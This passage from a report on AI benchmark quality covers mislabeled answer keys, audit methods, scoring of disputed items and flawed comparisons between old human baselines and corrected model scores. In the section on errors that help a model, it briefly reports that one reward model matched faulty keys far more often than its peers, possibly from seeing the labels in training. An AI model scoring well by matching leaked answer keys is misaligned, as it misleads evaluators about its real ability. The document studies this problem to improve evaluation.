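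Land and Bikel's data covered 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, which combined the opinions of several strong models, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabeled, excluding those it considered merely subjective. A mistake common to strong models could therefore count as a correct detection. Land and Bikel also note that a hard question can produce the same pattern as a wrong key, because weak models sometimes guess correctly while strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer. They therefore treat the flagged questions as a list for human review.

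The method also misses an estimated 40% or more of the mislabeled or subjective questions. It flagged 874 questions, of which 81%, or about 710, were mislabeled or subjective. Of the roughly 18,300 questions it didn't flag, 3%, or about 550, were also mislabeled or subjective.

The method flagged six of the 165 sampled questions (4%) from GPQA Diamond, one of the seven benchmarks. This is close to the rough estimate of 3% for questions that both original experts had answered correctly, and far below the pessimistic estimate of 15%. However, no expert has confirmed the six, and the method may have missed other questions where models' answers match a faulty key.

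### Errors that help a model

Both statistical methods look for questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. If strong models match a wrong key, because they learned it in training or make the same mistake as the question's writer, the question looks sound. If every model gives the same answer, there is no pattern to analyze. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 such questions (8%) before fitting their equation, and on most of them every model had matched the key. They separately examined the smaller group that every model failed.

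They found one clear sign that errors in an answer key can raise a model's score. Four of the benchmarks test which of several responses is best, and the panel included six reward models, which are trained to score responses by how much people would like them. On questions flagged as mislabeled, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. If 10% of a test's labels were wrong in this way, the model would gain 4 points relative to its peers.

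Researchers can look for errors that raise models' scores by auditing questions that models get right. For *BioEVAL*, a bioengineering benchmark, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers a mixture of the 20 multiple-choice questions with the lowest model accuracy and the 20 with the highest, without telling them which were which. The reviewers flagged 21 of the 40, so at least one flagged question was among the 20 that models had answered best.

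*From Small to Large* describes a medical audit that found no such case. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 exam questions without seeing any other model's answers. A question stayed flagged only if a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, also rejected that key.

| Questions reviewed | Number | Flags that stood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 |
| Disputed among the four leading models | 445 | 60 |
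| Random sample of those that all twelve solved | 60 | 0 |

These results from *From Small to Large* (2026) support the practice of checking failures first. But finding no faults in 60 questions rules out only a fault rate above about 5%, with 95% confidence. On an easy benchmark, the questions that every model solves can far outnumber the rest, and a 4% fault rate among 1,000 such questions would mean 40 bad keys. The reviewing was also model-based, so a misconception common to models could have hidden the errors this sample was meant to reveal. Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points and did not change the ranking, except to separate two tied models.

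Much larger gains came from an audit of six physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers examine questions in their own subfields. For four of the benchmarks, the experts looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in separate runs. The table gives that model's scores on five of the six. Counts of correct answers are averages over four attempts, calculated from the percentages.

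| Benchmark | Questions, before and after | Score, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE physics questions | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.2 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.7 |

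The scores all rise, but for different reasons. On the HLE questions, GPT-5.6 Sol had slightly fewer correct answers after the audit, so the 31-point gain comes entirely from the smaller number of questions. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the gain comes from better grading. PHYBench's grader had given no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is equal. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, the experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed only one. The model then solved about 12 more, which is better evidence that the old score understated its ability.

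The sixth benchmark, CritPt, shows how much a score can depend on who does the scoring. Artificial Analysis had measured 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers, so their physicists worked out new ones. Against these answers, the model scored 82.6% on the original wording of 56 of the challenges. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the evaluation procedure because they had seen grading errors on other benchmarks. Without the official answers, though, they couldn't tell which of the earlier failures came from grading errors and which from errors in the answer key.

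Auditing only one model's failures can also give that model an unfair lead. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 questions, 200 of them with faulty keys. Two models each solve 60% of the 800 sound questions and independently match the key on 50 of the faulty ones, so both score 53%. If experts review the first model's failures and remove every faulty question among them, they remove 150 questions, all of which that model had failed.

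| | Before the audit | After removing the first model's faulty failures | After removing all faulty questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 53.0% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Second model | 53.0% | 57.9% | 60.0% |

The first model keeps all 50 of its lucky points, while the second loses about 38 of its 50, as would a person in its place. The HLE physics results follow this pattern. Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were almost tied, at 47.3% and 47.0%. After experts reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, it led by 78.7% to 75.7%. With only 116 questions left, the 3-point lead could be chance, but choosing questions this way would also favor GPT-5.6 Sol.

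Another approach is to check the tasks without looking at how anyone answered them. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect the instructions, answers and grading rules of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major fault in 25.7% of them, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. People checked 56 of these findings and fully confirmed 73%. If that rate held for all the flagged tasks, about 19% of the tasks inspected would have a confirmed major fault, not counting any the model missed.

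In principle, this method can catch errors in either direction. Wang and colleagues found that removing the tasks with reported faults from two benchmarks for AI agents raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the rankings. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, so high fault rates in coding are not just an artifact of automated review.

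### Old human scores beside new model scores

The auditors rescored models but did not retest people. The expert reviewers could see the key, and in the physics audit also the model's answer, so their verdicts don't measure how often an expert would solve the questions unaided. Any published human baseline for these benchmarks still describes performance on the old questions with the old key.

Comparing that baseline with a corrected model score can change which one is higher. The commonsense items that Palta and colleagues flagged using plausibility ratings are a real example.

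| | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, all items | 89.1% | 87.4% |
| People, flagged items removed | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4, flagged items removed | 89.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4's apparent lead over the old human score | 0.8 points | 4.6 points |
| People's actual lead on the same items | 4.5 points | 0.6 points |

Without the flagged items, GPT-4 still scored lower than people on both benchmarks. Someone who retested only GPT-4 and kept the old human score would wrongly conclude that it had overtaken people on both.

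If a person's accuracy under the old key is $a$ on sound items and $g$ on faulty ones, and $u$ is the share of items that are faulty, the old baseline is lower than $a$ by $u(a-g)$. If 26% of a benchmark's questions were faulty, about the share that Zhai and colleagues corrected in HLE, an expert who would get 90% on both the sound and the corrected questions, but who matched the old key on only 15% of the faulty ones, would have had a baseline of 70.5%. A model that scored 80% on the corrected version would be nearly 10 points above that old baseline, but 10 points below the expert's score on the corrected version.

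The effect should be smaller on MMLU, one of the tests on which models have passed established human levels. Wang and colleagues cite a re-annotation that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU items. Removing those items could still raise a human score by a few points.

An outdated baseline can also be too high. If people share the misconception behind a wrong key, they gain points that correcting the key would remove. The original annotators of the headphones item mostly chose "follows", and similar people taking the test might have matched that key. Human scores from validators who helped choose the items carry the same risk. Model scores alone therefore can't show whether a baseline is too high or too low.

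Corrections can also make older model scores obsolete. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch AI found errors requiring correction or removal in about 42% of the original problems in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark. It adds that scores from before the second version, dated June 2026, are hard to compare with later ones. Developers can usually rerun a current model within days, but repeating a human test requires recruiting and paying suitable people again.

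If researchers only remove items or change the key, they can rescore people's original answers without running a new test, provided someone saved the answers item by item. Reworded questions need a new test. A person who answered an ambiguous physics problem might have solved a clear version, or might have failed it for lack of knowledge, and researchers can't tell which from the old answer.

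## Scoring and reporting rules for a fairer comparison

Designers who know which items people dispute still have to decide how to score them. The table lists five options.

| Method | What it fixes | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the items | Nobody loses points for a defensible answer | The test may become narrower and easier, and old human scores no longer apply |
| Report them separately | Readers can see how much of a gap comes from disputed items | Each group has fewer items, so its score is less certain |
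| Accept several answers | Every defensible answer earns the point | Someone must list the acceptable answers, and guessing pays better |
| Score against the spread of human answers | A 58-to-42 split no longer counts as a clear verdict | Each item needs many answers, and the spread includes people's mistakes |
| Allow "no valid answer" | Solvers get credit for spotting a faulty item | Solvers can overuse the option on sound items |

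Reporting scores on disputed and undisputed items separately loses the least information, because readers can still calculate the total or ignore the disputed items. The main drawback is that the separate scores are less precise. On 500 items, a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points. If 100 of those items are disputed and the solver gets 60% of them right, the score on the disputed items has a standard error of 4.9 points. Someone other than the test-takers also has to decide which items are disputed, or the sorting can reverse the result.

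### Accepting more than one answer

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to score items with more than one correct answer. In one example, the task is to judge whether the statement "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American who knows "Cheesehead" as a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team may answer no, while a Dutch person who knows it as a slur from the Second World War may answer yes.

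Whether a question is ambiguous, like this one, or has a vague threshold, like "half of all Americans", Guerdan and colleagues collect the answers that are correct under at least one reasonable interpretation into a *valid response set*, $V$. For the Cheesehead question, $V$ contains both yes and no. If $\hat{Y}$ is the solver's answer and $K$ is the answer in the key, the usual score and their proposed one are

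$$M = P(\hat{Y} = K) \qquad\text{and}\qquad M^* = P(\hat{Y} \in V)$$

Suppose ten people answer the question, six say no, and the designer therefore puts "no" in the key.

| Solver | Answer | Score with "no" as the key | Score with either answer accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten people | 6 no, 4 yes | 60% | 100% |
| First model | no | 100% | 100% |
| Second model | yes | 0% | 100% |

With a single key, the first model leads people by 40 points and the second trails them by 60, although both answers are reasonable. Accepting either answer removes both gaps, but it also makes the item useless for comparing solvers, because someone who has never heard the word also earns the point. If a fifth of the items on a yes/no test accept both answers, guessing scores 60% instead of 50%. The designer therefore has to recalculate the score for guessing and rescore people under the new rule. Otherwise,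 the comparison has the same fault as the one that put GPT-4.1 ahead of people on Winoground.

In an experiment by Guerdan and colleagues on randomly generated data, the single-key score was lower than the true score, and the difference grew with the share of items that had several correct answers. This has to happen if the key's answer is always one of the acceptable ones. The experiment doesn't show how large the difference is on any real benchmark, or whether it is larger for models than for people.

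Listing the acceptable answers to every item can be too expensive, so Guerdan and colleagues also calculate a range for the true score from partial information. One version requires only an estimate of how many items have several correct answers. The other requires identifying those items and gives a much narrower range. Designers can find likely candidates by looking for items on which raters disagree.

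Suppose a person matches the answer key on 78 of 100 yes/no items and a model matches it on 83. Of the 100 items, 20 may have two correct answers, and the key always lists an acceptable one. If the benchmark's designer knows only how many items are disputed, the person's true score could be anywhere from 78 to 98, and the model's from 83 to 100. If the designer knows which items are disputed, and the person differed from the key on nine of them and the model on three, the ranges shrink to 78–87 for the person and 83–86 for the model. The ranges still overlap, so the model's five-point lead doesn't establish that it did better. On the 80 undisputed items, the person got 67 right and the model got 66.

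Crowdworkers can help list the acceptable answers. In Liu and colleagues' AmbiEnt experiment, the majority vote recovered the full set of readings and their labels for 89.7% of the ambiguous items. But the method works only when the solver chooses from fixed options, because nobody can list every acceptable summary of an article in advance.

When a language model does the grading, using a single key can also distort the choice of grader. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found that the usual method, choosing the grader that agrees most with one human label per item, can select a grader that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*).

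### The dispute over removing items

Bowman and Dahl want test items to have reliably correct labels. Their case is strongest for very accurate models, where the differences worth measuring are small. A rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors (5%) as a rise from 80% to 81%, but detecting the smaller rise takes about a hundred times as many items. If 1% of the labels are open to dispute, a gain of 0.1 points could come entirely from those items.

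Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, oppose removing disputed items. They argue that removal discards information and limits testing to easy cases, which raises scores and hides the real difficulty of the task. Labels can vary because annotators differ in background and values, because some items have several correct labels, and because the same person may answer differently on another day. Disagreement is common even in apparently objective work, such as labeling parts of speech. On hate speech, two groups of annotators can each agree strongly among themselves and still reach opposite verdicts. A test that excludes such posts would poorly measure how a model handles them.

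Guerdan and colleagues make a similar point about tests of safety and harm. Many people regard judgments about what is safe or harmful as inherently subjective, so removing every ambiguous item would leave designers unable to test much of what they care about.

Bowman and Dahl recommend removing only erroneous items and say that designers should "properly handle" ambiguous ones, although Basile and colleagues present the pair as opponents who want to eliminate flaws from the data. The two groups disagree more sharply about whether the spread of human answers is a good target for a model.

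One way to use the spread is to compare it with the probabilities that a model gives to each answer. Basile and colleagues recommend measures such as cross-entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\,\ln q(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of people who gave answer $y$, $q(y)$ is the model's probability for it, and lower values are better. On the Cheesehead item, where six of ten people said no, a model that gives "no" a probability of 60% gets 0.67, the lowest value possible. A model that gives it 99% gets 1.85, and one that gives it 10% gets 1.42. The second model does worse than the third because it is so confident, even though only the second would choose the majority's answer.

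Basile and colleagues cite a 2021 competition that scored models by cross-entropy on five datasets of text and images. Models built to account for disagreement scored best in nearly all cases. They also describe a proposal to train a model on each annotator's labels, test it against that annotator, and average the results. This preserves minority views that a majority vote would discard, but the designer must know who gave each answer.

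Supporters of reliable labels can object that the spread of raters' answers includes mistakes. Basile and colleagues list lapses of attention among the causes of disagreement, so a model scored against the spread gets credit for predicting those lapses. Guerdan and colleagues add that the spread is a meaningful target only if the raters resemble the people who will use the model. Defenders of the spread can reply that a majority vote comes from the same raters and includes their careless answers. The vote also hides how many people disagreed, and it can still be wrong when there are few raters.

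For most reasoning benchmarks, the argument for reliable labels is stronger, because a model shouldn't try to reproduce people's wrong answers to questions that have an objective answer. The argument for keeping the spread of answers is stronger for questions about people's reactions, like the one about Ash's test. Designers of mixed benchmarks can include both kinds of item and report them separately, which preserves the information without making the main score harder to interpret.

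Scoring against the spread of people's answers also makes it hard to compare people with models. A person who answers "no" has in effect given "yes" a probability of zero, so their cross-entropy is infinite if anyone else said yes. Designers would need to compare the answers of one half of the group with those of the other half, or ask people to estimate how a group would split, which is a different task from giving their own answer.

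### Problems where the correct response is to find the flaw

Some tests deliberately include unsolvable items and give credit for recognizing them. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, includes 99 flawed problems. Contributors submitted them as ordinary problems, and reviewers rejected them because they contained a contradiction, lacked a necessary assumption or had no unique answer. A model gets credit only if it points out that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. It gets none for a specific answer or for a refusal that doesn't address the mathematics.

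The table shows five of the eleven main models tested, all from before mid-2026. The last column covers the benchmark's other 340 problems, which are meant to be sound and are mostly at graduate or research level.

| Model | Flawed problems, average of three attempts | Flawed problems, at least one success in three | Other problems, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% | 9.6% |
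| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 50.5% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

GLM-5 was best at spotting flaws but solved less than a third as many ordinary problems as Gemini 3 Pro. When Son and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the share of ordinary problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 26.5%, but its success rate on flawed problems fell from 60.6% to 52.5%. Longer reasoning may have made the model more likely to produce an answer to a problem that had none.

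These results don't show whether models are worse than people at spotting flaws, because nobody gave the 99 problems to human test-takers. Son and colleagues tested 25 people in five teams, but on 79 problems from other parts of the collection. The reviewers who rejected the flawed problems aren't a fair comparison either, since they were looking for faults and could compare several models' solutions with the contributor's own. A fair human test would give people a mixture of sound and flawed problems, with the same instructions as the models.

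Mixing sound problems with flawed ones matters because a solver could do well on the flawed ones by calling everything flawed. One of Son and colleagues' summary scores averages the success rates over three attempts on each set. Gemini 3 Pro gets 47.3% on this measure. A program that declared every problem ill-posed would get 50% without solving any mathematics, if the grader accepted verdicts without explanations. Reporting how often a solver wrongly rejects a sound problem would expose this strategy.

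A solver can also be right to reject a problem that the designers believe is sound. An outside organization checked a random sample from the full collection and flagged about 5% of it for possible issues, including errors, ambiguity and the checkers' own misunderstandings. Son and colleagues dealt with the flagged cases and estimate that at most 5% of items have substantive errors. If any of the 340 items has such an error, a solver who correctly identifies it loses the point.

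Other researchers create the flaws themselves. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) introduces *UnsolvableQA*, for which a language model inserted contradictions into solvable competition problems and people checked the final test set. Each original problem can then serve as a sound counterpart to its flawed version. However, inserted contradictions may be easier to notice than a mathematician's accidental mistakes. *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) uses a stricter grading rule, requiring an answer to explicitly state the same contradiction as a reference answer. This rule gives no credit to a program that calls every problem flawed, but it could also penalize someone who finds a different, real flaw.

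### What current standards require of a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers reports on tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but its rules for human baselines would suit most benchmarks. A developer must at least state the number of participants, their qualifications, their score, how much time they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, the developer must also report the margin of error, how the participants were recruited and motivated, how long they spent on a typical question, and any important differences between the human test and the model's. All of this must appear in the developer's own report, even if someone else ran the human test. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison.

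In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against this standard, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks solvers to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the test. Google did not, but it was the only one to give confidence intervals for its model's result.

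When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had to select every correct option, while the model had to choose only one. This difference favors the model, as scores for o3 and its predecessor o1 suggest:

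| Answer format | o1 | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose one option | 59% | 59% |
| Select every correct option | 35% | 44% |

The easier format lowered the bar by 15 points or more and hid o3's improvement over o1. Reed and colleagues disclose the mismatch in a caption, but a reader who saw only the scores would miss it. All three reviewers also helped write the standard. The model reports came out before the standard, so the results show early practice rather than compliance with it. The reviewers have the impression that reports have since become more detailed.

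*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scores benchmarks on 46 criteria, with 0, 5, 10 or 15 points for each. On human performance, a benchmark gets 10 points if its designers report a score and 15 if they also explain how they measured it and whether the people tested were average or expert. A well-described test of three volunteers could therefore earn full marks. The points are for disclosure, which helps readers judge a baseline but doesn't make it good. Other criteria cover the score for guessing and the lowest and highest possible scores. Of the 24 benchmarks assessed, 14 had neither repeated runs of the same model nor any measure of uncertainty.

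*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets requirements for both testing and reporting. People and AI systems should get the same tasks, instructions, examples, response format and tools. The human sample should be large and demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Researchers would then report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each of ten mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, along with the uncertainty.

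The rule about response formats would have helped on Winoground, where people could only answer yes or no while models gave graded scores. Reporting the percentage of people a model outperforms would also avoid having to choose between the 60% human average and the 100% panel score, which complicates claims about ARC-AGI-2. But the proposed sample would not suit graduate science questions. Most adults would be guessing, so beating them would not show that a model matches a chemist.

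Testing people and models under identical conditions doesn't solve the problem of disputed items, since a model may still have learned which answers are scored as correct. Burnell and colleagues want independent auditors to check the tasks, which could catch some faulty items before testing.

### What to check before accepting a claim

A claim of superhuman performance can need careful reading even when the questions are fair. On the 79 problems that Son and colleagues gave to both people and models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.8%. The five human teams together solved 50.6%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. But each team had only about four and a half hours, or less than three and a half minutes per problem. One team of mathematics students attempted 38 problems and solved 30. It solved 79% of the problems it attempted but scored only 38% overall, because unattempted problems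 counted as failures. The team could choose which problems to try, so 79% probably overestimates what it would have scored on the full set with unlimited time. The result supports the claim that Gemini solved more problems than the teams could in one sitting, but it doesn't show how many the teams could have solved in a few days.

The table lists what a reader needs to know before accepting a claim that a model is above or below human level, and the error that each piece of information prevents.

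| Information needed | Error it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Whether people and the model answered the same items, with the same key and scoring rule | Comparing a model's corrected score with an old human score, which would wrongly put GPT-4 ahead of people on Social IQa |
| Whether the human figure is an average, a majority vote or a solved-by-someone rate | Taking the 100% human panel on ARC-AGI-2 for a typical person's score |
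| How many people took part, who they were, and what training and pay they received | Treating hurried crowdworkers as experts, or one unusually good tester as an average person |
| Time limits, tools and answer format for both sides | Mistaking lack of time, or a harder answer format, for lack of ability |
| The number of items and the margin of error | Treating a 3-point lead as real when people answered only 100 items |
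| How designers chose the items, and whether the human test-takers helped to choose them | Accepting a human score of 100% that the filter guaranteed, or a gap that comes from keeping only the items models failed |
| How many items are disputed, who identified them, and both sides' scores without them | Blaming a model for defensible answers, or crediting it for guessing which one is in the key |
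| Whether the model trained on the benchmark's labels or saw its answers | Mistaking familiarity with the key for better reasoning |
| The score for guessing and the human ceiling | Treating points gained from a more lenient scoring rule, or from matching faulty labels, as progress |
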